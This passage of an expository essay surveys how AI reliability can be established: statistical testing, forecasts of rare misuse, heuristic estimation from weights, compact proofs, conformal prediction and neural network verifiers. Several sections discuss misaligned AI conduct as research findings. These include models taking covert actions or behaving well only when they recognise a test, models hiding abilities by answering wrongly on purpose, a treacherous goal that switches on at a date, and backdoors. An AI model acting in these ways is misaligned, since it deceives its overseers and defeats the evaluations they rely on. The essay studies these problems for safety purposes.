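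However, somebody has to judge all the outputs, which can take longer than producing them. The copies also need an environment to act in, and if that environment is simulated, the results hold in reality only if the simulator is accurate. A proof depends on the same kind of assumption about its world model.

### Where the remaining confidence comes from

People trust aircraft whose software has not run for 340,000 years, so they must be relying on something besides test results. Littlewood and Strigini analyse this using Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief and updates it on evidence. They derive that, for an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge, software that has run for t hours without a failure has a 50 per cent chance of running for another t hours without one.

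An observer who begins with some confidence does only slightly better. In a simple case of their formula, her median estimate of the time to failure after testing is her initial median plus the number of hours tested. To reach a median of a million hours after a thousand hours of testing, she must have started with a median of 999,000 hours. The test contributes a thousandth of the final figure, and the rest needs some other justification.

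A good record with the same development method might supply it. If a method has succeeded ten times out of ten, and its user started with no opinion about it, the chance that it succeeds again is 11 in 12. That is encouraging for most purposes, but it leaves an 8 per cent chance that the next product falls short. It also assumes the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are.

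Traditional engineering has another source of confidence because most physical structures respond smoothly to stress. If a beam has held ten tonnes, engineers can expect it to hold five. Littlewood and Strigini note that software lacks this continuity, because a particular combination of ordinary inputs can make it fail. Neural networks have a similar problem, since a change too small for a person to see can alter the label a network gives an image.

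Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no such problems. Proofs can also contain mistakes, and finding a mistake reveals almost nothing about the system's true failure rate, which could still be very low or very high.

Experiments also cannot settle whether proof is better than the alternatives at this level of reliability. Butler and Finelli observe that researchers can compare formal verification with other methods only on systems that fail often enough to produce data. For the most reliable systems, they have to choose a method by extrapolating or by reasoning without experiments. Testing cannot demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion hours, whether or not the system has been formally verified.

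*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, while recognising that it is very difficult to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way. Developers usually combine test results with other evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

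Mass use eventually provides the hours of operation that testing can't. Until a large outage in January 1990, American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, and their operators could know this because they had so many switches in service. A chatbot that answers a billion queries a day could in principle produce a very tight bound on its failure rate within a day, if someone checked the answers. This is a reasonable way to learn about rude or mistaken replies, but a poor way to learn about failures that would be unacceptable to society even once.

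### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

The 3/n rule treats every trial as a pass or a fail. Testers can learn more from each trial if they can measure how close it came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this by estimating the probability that each query will produce some dangerous behaviour. A query that the model nearly always refuses may still have a one-in-a-million chance of producing instructions for making a poison. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so researchers can calculate the chance of a particular sentence without waiting for it to appear.

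They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries increases. Suppose testers try 1,000 queries. For the most dangerous 1 per cent, the probability is at least 10⁻⁶, and for the single worst query it is 10⁻⁴. Between the worst 1 in 100 and the worst 1 in 1,000, the exponent shrank by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be about 2.7 for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.8 for the worst in 100,000. Someone who tries 100,000 queries of this kind is therefore forecast to find one that works about once in 60 attempts, even though the worst query in the test worked only once in 10,000.

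In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest results, on a scale where this steady shrinking of the exponent appears as a line. They justify this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from shorter records. According to the theory, the extremes of many distributions take one of a few standard shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume one of them.

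They tested the method on queries about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, generating 100,000 queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts for this kind of misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. They also used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the single worst query among as many as 90,000, and report that 72 per cent of those forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the results.

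These results are useful but rough. The average error for the worst query was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 per cent figure, the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. A developer could reasonably use such a forecast to decide which behaviours need attention first, but it would be unwise to rely on it as the only evidence that a behaviour will not occur.

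The method also has to extrapolate further in practice than it did in these experiments. A billion queries is about ten thousand times 90,000, and Butler and Finelli warn that a model that is accurate where people can check it may not be accurate beyond that range. Jones and colleagues also assume that queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries, and they study only attackers who do not adapt.

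### When use differs from the tests

The 3/n rule makes the same assumption, and even a modest distribution shift can make it unreliable. Suppose that only ten of the technician's 1,000 evenings were cold snaps. She then has only ten trials in cold snaps, and a thermostat that fails in 26 per cent of cold snaps would still pass all ten about one time in 20. If half of next winter's evenings are cold snaps, the overall failure rate could be about 13 per cent, even if her test results were not especially lucky.

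Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure for one environment into a figure for another. A proof has an advantage here, because if the technician proves that the room stays warm whenever it is above −10 degrees outside, the result doesn't depend on how many evenings are cold, and she can tell from the premise when it stops applying.

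Testers can respond by sampling the rare conditions more heavily, so that 1,000 of the trials are cold snaps. Developers can restrict a system to the conditions they tested, release it to a few users first, and keep measuring as more people use it. Jones and colleagues suggest that data from an early trial with users can partly correct for the difference between test and use, though not for changes over time. These methods work best when the shift is gradual and someone can see it. They work less well when the system itself causes the shift, for example because users learn to trust it with more important decisions.

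### Goals that fit every test

The philosopher Marcus Arvan goes further. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article in Scientific American, he claims to have proved that no testing can show whether a language model has learned the goals its developers intended. A model might have learned to tell humans the truth, or to tell them the truth only until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Both rules fit all the data from before that date, so he concludes that no research could have told them apart in time. The date has passed, but anyone can restate the argument with a later one.

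Arvan's argument is logically correct, but it applies to every conclusion drawn from past observations. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that all the evidence for "emeralds are green" fits equally well with "emeralds are green until some future date and blue afterwards". If Arvan's argument alone showed that safety testing is an illusion, it would show the same about every experiment in medicine.

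It would also undermine his own proposal, which is to manage AI as societies manage people, with police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad behaviour. The evidence that deterrence works is finite too, and it is equally consistent with deterrence failing tomorrow. Proofs about AI systems wouldn't fully avoid the problem, because the world model in a proof relies on the same kind of inference, for example that a heater will be no more powerful next year than it is today.

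A better version of the argument would give some reason to take the treacherous rule seriously. In Bayesian terms, evidence that two hypotheses predict equally well leaves their relative odds unchanged. If a tester initially thought the treacherous rule was a thousandth as likely as the honest one, she should still think so after a million passed tests. The tests rule out many other hypotheses, such as that the model lies at random, but the odds she gives these two depend on what else she knows.

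People have good reasons to dismiss the strange hypothesis about emeralds, since nothing about an emerald responds to dates. A language model can respond to a date, but this also allows a test that is impossible with emeralds. Testers can tell the model that it is 2031 and that it controls the power grid, and watch what it does. The two rules predict different behaviour in that test, provided the model takes the scenario to be real.

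### Models that recognise tests

Arvan does give a reason to expect treachery, which is that language models detect when people are testing them and respond accordingly. This is an empirical claim, and there is now good evidence for part of it. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained two OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that mattered to a task. In test scenarios unlike those used in training, the rate of covert actions by one of them, o3, fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

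But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. The researchers found evidence that this awareness made the models act covertly less often, so the researchers could not rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement.

Suppose a model recognises a fraction r of its tests and behaves well whenever it recognises one. If it fails at rate p in ordinary use, it fails at rate (1 − r)p in testing, so after n tests without a failure the upper bound on p is about 3/((1 − r)n) instead of 3/n. If the model recognises 90 per cent of its tests, testers need ten times as many to get the same bound, and if it recognises all of them, no number of tests is enough.

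The real situation may be worse, because this calculation assumes that the model is equally likely to recognise every test. A scenario in which it can copy itself to another server is probably easier to recognise as a test than a request to tidy a spreadsheet. The model may therefore be most likely to recognise tests for the failures that would do the most harm.

Testers can respond by monitoring the model in ordinary use and by making their scenarios more realistic, for example by building them from records of real conversations. They can also measure how well the model recognizes tests by mixing test transcripts with transcripts of real use and asking it which are which. A high score shows that the model can tell them apart, but a low score is harder to interpret because the model could hide this ability by giving wrong answers on purpose.

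## Methods between proof and testing

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, but its weights do not change. Researchers can study the weights without running the model or attempting a full proof of safety. They can deduce an estimate from the weights, or prove a weaker property than the one they want. They can also ignore the weights and prove something about how often the model's predictions are wrong.

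### Presuming independence

A heuristic argument is an explicit argument for an estimate. Unlike the conclusion of a proof, the estimate may change when someone adds further considerations. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) aim to make such arguments as precise as proofs. They start from what mathematicians already do when nobody knows how two quantities are related, which is to presume that the quantities are independent and estimate the average of their product as the product of their averages.

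Suppose a program computes two bits, A and B, and each is 1 for half of the program's inputs. From these facts alone, we can prove only that both bits are 1 for somewhere between 0 and 1/2 of the inputs. The presumption of independence gives a single estimate, 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If someone then reads the code and finds that B is a copy of A, the estimate rises to 1/2, because both bits are 1 whenever A is. It would fall to 0 if B were the opposite of A.

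The first estimate relied partly on nobody having noticed a connection, so a new argument that reveals one can change the estimate. A proved conclusion still follows from its assumptions when someone adds more, so the range from 0 to 1/2 was correct before anyone read the code and is still correct afterwards. Mathematicians sometimes withdraw a published proof, but only because one of its steps was always invalid.

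Number theorists often use these arguments. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, and nobody has proved that there are infinitely many. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so the presumption of independence gives an estimate of about N/(ln N)² pairs, which grows without limit. Mathematicians have since noticed several connections between the primality of x and that of x + 2. For example, if x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Together, the known connections raise the estimate by about 30 per cent.

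But the same reasoning predicts, with probability 1, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 1. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even and 2 is the only even prime. The stated probability allowed for chance but did not account for this connection between consecutive numbers. A safety estimate for a car has the same flaw if it treats the failures of two sensors as independent when fog can blind both.

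Heuristic arguments have sometimes reached the right conclusion long before anyone found a proof. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) mentions one that Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam gave in 1971 for Fermat's last theorem, more than twenty years before Andrew Wiles proved it. Christiano and colleagues looked at a sample from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and guessed that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for over 75 per cent of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because without precise rules nobody can measure how often people would find equally convincing arguments for false conclusions.

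### What a good estimator would have to do

A proof checker accepts a proof or rejects it. Christiano and colleagues want a program that takes a question and any number of heuristic arguments and always returns a best guess, even if it receives no arguments. They list six properties that it should have:

1. Its estimate of a known constant is that constant.
2. Its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates.
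3. If someone proves that a quantity is not negative, a matching argument keeps the estimate from being negative, whatever other arguments the program receives.
4. Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
5. Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
6. If no argument suggests a connection between two quantities, its estimate of their product is the product of its estimates.

In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six. One simple candidate takes the midpoint between the best proved lower and upper bounds. Suppose we can prove only that A and B are each 0 or 1. The midpoint rule then gives each of the four possible combinations a probability of 1/2. These probabilities add up to 2, but they should add up to 1 because exactly one combination must occur.

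Another candidate works through a circuit of logic gates and treats the inputs to every gate as independent. On an example with three input bits, it estimates that the circuit returns 1 about 47 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 25 per cent. A third candidate tracks any correlations identified in the arguments, but it sometimes returns probabilities below 0 or above 1.

The list of properties doesn't require a valid argument to always improve the estimate, because a valid argument can make it worse. Suppose three unknown numbers are each +1 or −1, so the best guess for their sum is 0. Someone proves that the first is +1, and the best guess rises to 1. If the other two are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the new estimate is further from it than the old one. Anyone who knows the answer can choose valid arguments that mislead in this way. So heuristic arguments selected by an untrusted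 AI, unlike a proof, aren't safe to rely on even if each one is valid.

### Estimating from weights instead of samples

Christiano, Neyman and Xu wrote their paper at the Alignment Research Center, which wants to use heuristic arguments to find rare and dangerous behaviour in neural networks. In 2025 the center adopted the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output at least as well as someone could by running the network on random inputs.

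The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how understanding a network's structure might reduce the number of samples needed to estimate a rare risk. Suppose a network causes a catastrophe only when three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, and a tester would need about 10¹⁸ samples to see one. Someone who understands the structure can measure each condition separately, with about three million samples in total. But the estimate depends heavily on independence. If two of the conditions always occur together, the chance is 10⁻¹², a million times higher.

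The organisation conjectures that every network has an explanation not much longer than its list of weights, and that an algorithm given this explanation could match the accuracy of sampling in the same computing time. It doesn't expect people to understand these explanations. An algorithm would build each one by tracking how the network's weights change during training. This partly answers the worry about misleading arguments, because the explanation would not come from the network.

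Without a good explanation, such an estimator can do far worse than sampling. Suppose it starts with an argument that a network's average output is 0, then checks 100 inputs and gets 1 each time. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. The proposed estimator would change its answer only for the 100 inputs it checked, because it has no argument that they represent the rest. If the network always returns 1, the estimate will stay near 0 until someone supplies an argument explaining the constant output.

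By late 2025, the Alignment Research Center had reported methods that were competitive with sampling on some mathematical problems, such as estimating the chance that a random direction lies on the positive side of every plane in a randomly chosen set. It also had early results for untrained networks, but only partial progress on networks with two layers of weights in which only the second layer had been trained.

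It published the results for untrained networks in 2026. A single unit is enough to show the idea. Suppose the unit computes 3x₁ − 4x₂ and replaces negative results with zero, and the two inputs vary independently on a standard bell curve. Then 3x₁ − 4x₂ also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 5 because 3² + 4² = 5². A standard formula gives the unit's average output as 5/√(2π), or about 1.99, without averaging over thousands of random inputs.

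In later layers the numbers no longer follow a bell curve exactly, and they are correlated because they depend on the same inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) therefore carries several statistics from layer to layer, including the averages, the correlations between units and, in versions that need more computation, measures of how far the numbers depart from a bell curve. These departures are small in a wide network with random weights, because each unit adds up many weakly correlated numbers.

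Wu and colleagues tested the method on random networks with up to 256 units per layer and compared its estimates with averages over about 17 billion samples. With 256 units per layer and the same amount of arithmetic, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 on networks with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 on networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. They also proved that for a fixed number of layers, the advantage grows in proportion to the width. The proof covers the average error over many random networks, so it doesn't guarantee the estimate for any particular one. It also applies to networks with polynomial activation functions, not the ReLU.

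The method did especially well on rare events. Using about as much arithmetic as running 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30 per cent. Testing that many samples would almost never turn up such an event. The method also needs no examples of the rare behaviour, whereas Jones and colleagues could forecast it only by extrapolating from the worst queries they had found.

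However, all these networks were untrained, and the largest had fewer than a million weights. Training can create specific, strong relationships between units that the method would miss, and an attacker who plants a backdoor creates them on purpose. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction and predicts that extending it to trained networks will be much harder. It also reports that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has yet optimised the code.

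Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a very small network to imitate another, which worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. The hope is that developers could one day train models this way to avoid dangerous events that never occur in the training data. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes experiments on rare outputs of trained language models with one to four layers, which are far smaller than the models companies deploy.

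### Proofs built from an explanation

A proof about a network gives a guarantee rather than an estimate, and knowing the network's mechanism can make the proof shorter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* on 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained each transformer, which has about 8,300 weights, to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63.

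There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can run a network on all of them. This amounts to a proof because it checks every case, and it shows that the networks are right 99.92 per cent of the time on average. But each extra number in the input multiplies the work by more than 64, and the researchers could feasibly check inputs of no more than four numbers.

To find something shorter, they worked out how the networks do the task. A transformer assigns an amount of attention to each item in its input, then combines information from the items in those proportions. These networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and they copy what they attend to. If the input contains 40 and 30, then 40 gets over 200,000 times as much attention as 30, and the network returns 40.

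The first shortcut reduces the number of cases. Suppose the input is 12, 40, 7, 25. The networks treat the last number differently from the others, so the proof keeps 25 and the maximum, 40, and replaces the other two with two copies of either 12 or 7. If the network gives the right answer in both cases, it must also give the right answer to the original input, because attention only mixes the effects of 12 and 7. The proof therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. Shorter proofs also rely on attention depending almost entirely on a number's size. They group all the numbers well below the maximum and assume that the input contains the one that would push the network furthest toward a wrong answer.

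The researchers measured the length of a proof by the arithmetic it takes to compute the guarantee:

| Proof | Operations (rounded) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Checks inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also groups the smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a refinement for adding uncertain quantities | 2 million | 34.9% |
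| A short proof with a crude bound on one minor component | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The second proof is an excellent trade-off, since it guarantees about five percentage points less accuracy but requires roughly a four-millionth of the work. The last proof is useless. All five proofs are correct, and all describe the same networks, which are right 99.92 per cent of the time.

For each type of proof, Gross and colleagues proved that the calculation never overstates the accuracy, whatever the weights are, so a mistaken explanation cannot produce a false guarantee. If the explanation is wrong or incomplete, the calculation uses the worst case for whatever is left unexplained and returns a lower figure. The figure can therefore be used to grade explanations. Among proofs of the same length that simplified the attention mechanism, the guaranteed accuracy was usually higher for networks that the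 simplification fitted more closely.

The guarantee covers average accuracy on inputs drawn from a stated distribution, which in these experiments made every input equally likely. The method could bound other measures of performance, but only those that someone can define mathematically. Knowing that a model is 95 per cent accurate also doesn't reveal which inputs it gets wrong.

### Why noise loosens the bound

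After researchers have explained the main mechanism in a network, small irregularities in the weights remain unexplained. These usually do little harm because they mostly cancel out, but researchers can't rely on that in a proof without showing why it happens.

Suppose a calculation adds 100 errors of size 0.01, each positive or negative. If the signs are unrelated, the total will typically be about 0.1. The proof has to allow for all 100 having the same sign, so its bound is 1. If the network repeats this over four steps, and each step makes the bound ten times looser, the final bound will be 10,000 times larger than the typical error.

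Gross and colleagues ran into this problem in a network with a single layer. A product of four matrices determines most of its attention, and one simple pattern in that product is about 600 times stronger than the next. When they simplified the whole product, the error was small. When they simplified each matrix separately, which takes less work, they had to assume that the four errors combined in the worst way, and the guarantee became useless. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors stay small. If so, a short proof about a large network may often be impossible, even if people understand its main mechanism well.

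One suggestion is that heuristic arguments might help. An estimator would presume that the signs of the 100 errors are unrelated and return 0.1, but an attacker could defeat it by choosing weights that give the errors the same sign. The user would give up protection against the cases an attacker would look for.

Later work has mostly reduced the noise by finding better explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks trained to combine elements of a mathematical group, as in adding hours on a clock. Proofs based on a new explanation of these networks gave meaningful bounds for most of them, whereas proofs based on an earlier explanation gave none. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies transformers with layers of ReLU units, which the earlier ones lacked. It finds that these layers approximate an integral by adding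 up many thin slices, and uses this to look for ways to bound their behaviour without running them on every input.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports methods that find the parts of a vision network responsible for a behaviour and prove that those parts agree with the whole network throughout a region of inputs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes, however, that nobody knows how to get informative bounds from compact proofs for much larger models. Researchers also disagree about how much partial explanations of such models are worth without a proof.

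### Guarantees that ignore the mechanism

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's single prediction into a range or set of possible answers, and guarantees how often the truth will fall inside it. It works on a model of any size because it uses only the model's outputs. Randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to a network's inputs, has the same advantage.

Suppose a network predicts how warm a room will be in an hour. A technician randomly picks 99 past evenings that the network did not train on and records how far off each prediction was. She sorts the errors from smallest to largest and finds that the 95th is 0.8 degrees. For a new evening picked in the same way, she reports the network's prediction plus or minus 0.8 degrees. The true temperature has at least a 95 per cent chance of falling in that range.

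The proof ranks the new evening's error with the other 99, from smallest to largest. If nothing distinguishes the new evening from the rest, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 95 in 100 chance of being among the first 95, and so no larger than 0.8 degrees. Ties between errors can raise this chance but not lower it. In general, with n past cases and a permitted miss rate of α, the technician uses the error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

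This argument assumes nothing about how the network works or how accurate it is. An inaccurate network gets a wide range. The argument does require the 100 evenings to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have come is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled pack. Successive evenings generally aren't exchangeable, because the weather changes with the seasons. If the technician collects her 99 evenings in summer and uses the range in winter, the theorem no longer applies. *Science of Safe AI* raises the same concern about medicine, where each new patient might differ from the people in a model's training data.

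Even when the assumption holds, the 95 per cent is an average over all evenings. If cold snaps make up 5 per cent of them, the range could be wrong in every cold snap and right on every other evening. The 95 per cent is also an average over the different sets of 99 evenings the technician could have chosen, so an unlucky sample could give her a range that is too narrow.

For rare failures, the method needs about as much data as ordinary testing. To guarantee a miss rate of one in a million with a finite range, the technician needs at least 999,999 past cases with known correct answers. She can later check whether the range still holds by counting how often the true temperature falls outside it. She learns that temperature within the hour, but a hospital that uses the method for diagnoses may wait months to learn which were right.

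## What can be proved about a trained neural network

Conformal prediction guarantees how often the true value will fall inside a range, averaged over many cases. A network verifier is a program that reads a network's weights and tries to prove the stricter claim that the output meets a stated condition for every input in some region, including rare ones.

### Bounds and cases

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two ReLU units whose outputs it adds:

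y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The method that takes the least computation to find an upper limit on y is interval bounds, which means working out the range of each quantity from the ranges of the quantities before it. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, the first unit returns a value between 0 and 1. The second unit's output has the same range, so y is at most 2.

This bound is sound but loose. For y to reach 2, x₁ would have to be larger than x₂ and x₂ larger than x₁, which is impossible. Interval bounds don't rule this out because they treat the two units as if they had separate inputs.

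We can do better by splitting the problem into cases. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second unit returns 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, the first unit returns 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. So y never exceeds 1. No smaller upper limit would be correct, since the inputs 1 and 0 give y = 1.

The trouble is that there may be 2ⁿ cases if a network compares n separate pairs of inputs like this and later layers mix the results so that we can't treat each pair on its own.

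Better bounds can make some of the splitting unnecessary. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, describe a method that encloses the bent graph of each ReLU unit between straight lines. If a unit's sum h can be anything from −1 to 1, then ReLU(h) is never more than (h + 1)/2. Applying this to both units gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, and we get the exact answer without splitting into cases. But if we change the second unit to ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), the same method gives only y ≤ x₁ + 1/2, which can be as high as 1.5. The true maximum is still 1, but we have to split into cases again to prove it.

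Leading verifiers alternate between computing bounds and splitting the problem into cases. If the bounds are too loose to prove the property, the verifier splits on one unit and computes new bounds for each case. It repeats this until it has proved the property in every case, found an input that violates it, or run out of time.

Considering a smaller region also helps. If x₁ is between 0.8 and 0.9 and x₂ is between 0.1 and 0.2, then x₁ − x₂ is always positive. This settles whether each unit is active, and interval bounds alone give the exact range for y, from 0.6 to 0.8. This is one reason so many published proofs concern small regions around a known input.

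### Hard in the worst case

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network can violate a property made up of linear inequalities. Anyone can quickly check whether a given input violates the property. But a method that always decided quickly whether such an input exists could also be used to solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

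One of these problems is satisfiability, which is deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "a or b or not c", is true. A network can encode this problem if each input stands for a variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause above, a unit computes ReLU(c − a − b), which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Two more units per variable detect inputs strictly between 0 and 1. The clauses can all be true exactly when some input of 0s and 1s makes every clause unit return 0, so a fast verifier for all ReLU networks could quickly solve any satisfiability problem.

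This result is about the hardest networks, and a network trained for a useful task may be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 units and takes five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. One property they tested is that the network does not advise that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead, approaching, and within a certain range of distances.

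Those checks originally took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. The same 186 checks are now a standard benchmark in an annual competition for network verifiers. In 2026 the organisers allowed each tool just under two minutes per check.

### What verifiers attempt today

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe 3,618 problems on 553 networks. The smallest networks have about 100 parameters and the largest has 138 million. The table gives a few examples:

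| What the network does | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Controls a simulated drone | 275 | The drone is stable throughout a region of states |
| Classifies sentences from lists of numbers | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's rewordings gets the same class |
| Advises aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ten rules about the advice |
| Estimates the remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | Small sensor changes have small effects, and more wear never lengthens the estimate |
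| Classifies small photographs with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes to the pixels do not change the label |
| Classifies large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | Changes to some or all of the pixels do not change the label |

The organisers set these 3,618 problems, and the tools do not solve all of them. Only 18 concern the largest network. The people who proposed the transformers kept them narrow and only two or three layers deep, so that the problems would be worth attempting. These transformers label about 60 per cent of their test images correctly, on a task where ordinary networks exceed 95 per cent.

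In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2025) complain that "verified models are not real models", since new language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters. In *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) reviewed 46 studies published between 2020 and mid-2025 and also found persistent difficulties with large models and little real-world validation.

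A network's parameter count is only a rough guide to how hard it is to verify. One set of competition problems comes from Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but is harder to verify. It replaces units whose state is certain with units whose state is in doubt. Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this usually reduces accuracy.

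Ladner and colleagues report results for some of the best image classifiers trained for verification. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one network labels 83.5 per cent of the test images correctly. For 66.0 per cent of the test images, a verifier proved that the label stays correct if every colour value changes by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. For changes of up to 8 steps, a network trained for that range labelled 57.2 per cent of the test images correctly, and the verifier proved that the label stays correct for 35.5 per cent. Across six such networks, about 5 per cent of the attempted proofs ran out of time after 1,000 seconds.

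Each of these proofs covers every permitted change to one photograph. For a photograph outside the test set, the 66 per cent is a statistical estimate of the chance that a proof would succeed. To find out whether one does, a user has to run the verifier on that photograph.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can handle networks that are far too large for these verifiers. To classify an image, a computer makes many copies of it and adds random noise, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, to every pixel value. It then runs the network on each copy and returns the most common label.

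Suppose the network gives a noisy copy the label "dog" with probability p, and p is more than one half. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that the vote stays "dog" for every image less than a distance R away, where

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. For p = 0.977, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2, so with σ = 0.25 the radius is about 0.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change within this radius could alter one value in a CIFAR-10 photograph by almost half its range, or every value by about 2 steps in 255.

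The formula comes from treating the noisy copies as a cloud centred on the image, so that changing the image moves the cloud. In the worst case, the network has a flat boundary at right angles to the move, with "dog" on the near side and another label on the far side. If 97.7 per cent of the cloud is on the near side, the boundary is two standard deviations from the centre. Until the centre has moved that far, more than half of the cloud is still on the near side, so "dog" remains the most common label. Any other network with the same p labels at least as much of the moved cloud "dog", so the argument works for networks of any size.

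The formula is a theorem, but using it requires a value for p, which nobody can calculate exactly for a large network. Developers estimate p by sampling. If all 1,000 noisy copies get the label "dog", developers can be 99.9 per cent confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 2.5σ. There is up to a one in 1,000 chance that sampling overestimates this lower limit, so someone who certifies 10,000 images this way should expect up to about ten of the certificates to rely on a limit that is too high.

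Developers are in a better position than the technician was with her 1,000 evenings, because they generate the noise themselves from exactly the distribution the theorem requires. She had to assume that future evenings would resemble her sample. However, the certificate covers the vote and not the original network, and each vote takes many runs of the network.

### What a certificate of stability leaves out

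Verifiers and smoothing are mostly used to certify what Kwiatkowska and Zhang call local robustness, which means that the network correctly labels every input within a given distance of a chosen input. This guarantee is useful because a tiny change to an input can change a network's answer. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard-camera photograph in which changing a single pixel switched the answer from a red traffic light to a green one.

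But the certified regions can be very small. In one set of competition problems, on indoor object recognition for robots, the task is to determine whether the label stays the same when the camera moves by on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.

Stability is also different from correctness. A network that labels every picture "dog" is stable, and so is a chatbot that gives the same false answer however the user spells the question. In local robustness, the only standard of correctness is the label a person gave the chosen input. The ACAS Xu properties go further, because they specify which advice is wrong across a whole range of situations. Engineers can write such rules because the five inputs are physical quantities like distance and speed. The compact proofs of Gross and colleagues bounded accuracy, again for a task whose right answer is defined mathematically.

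There is no comparable definition of "does not deceive". It would have to relate a model's words to the facts, to what the model represents as true, and to what a listener would come to believe. The facts and the listener are not in the weights, and nobody knows how to write the remaining part as a condition on a network's internal numbers. "Causes no harm" is even harder to define, because it depends on what people do with the output. Dolcetti and colleagues note that for models that generate text or images, even identifying which properties to verify is difficult. One option is to reinterpret robustness as a requirement that similar prompts produce similar content.

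The sentence classifiers in the competition show how far current proofs are from these goals. One of them seems relevant to whether a chatbot will admit to being a machine when a user asks. The researchers collected sentences in which people ask this, generated rewordings of each, and used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers. For each sentence, they then drew the smallest box containing all its versions. The task is to prove that a small network classifies every point in the box as this kind of question.

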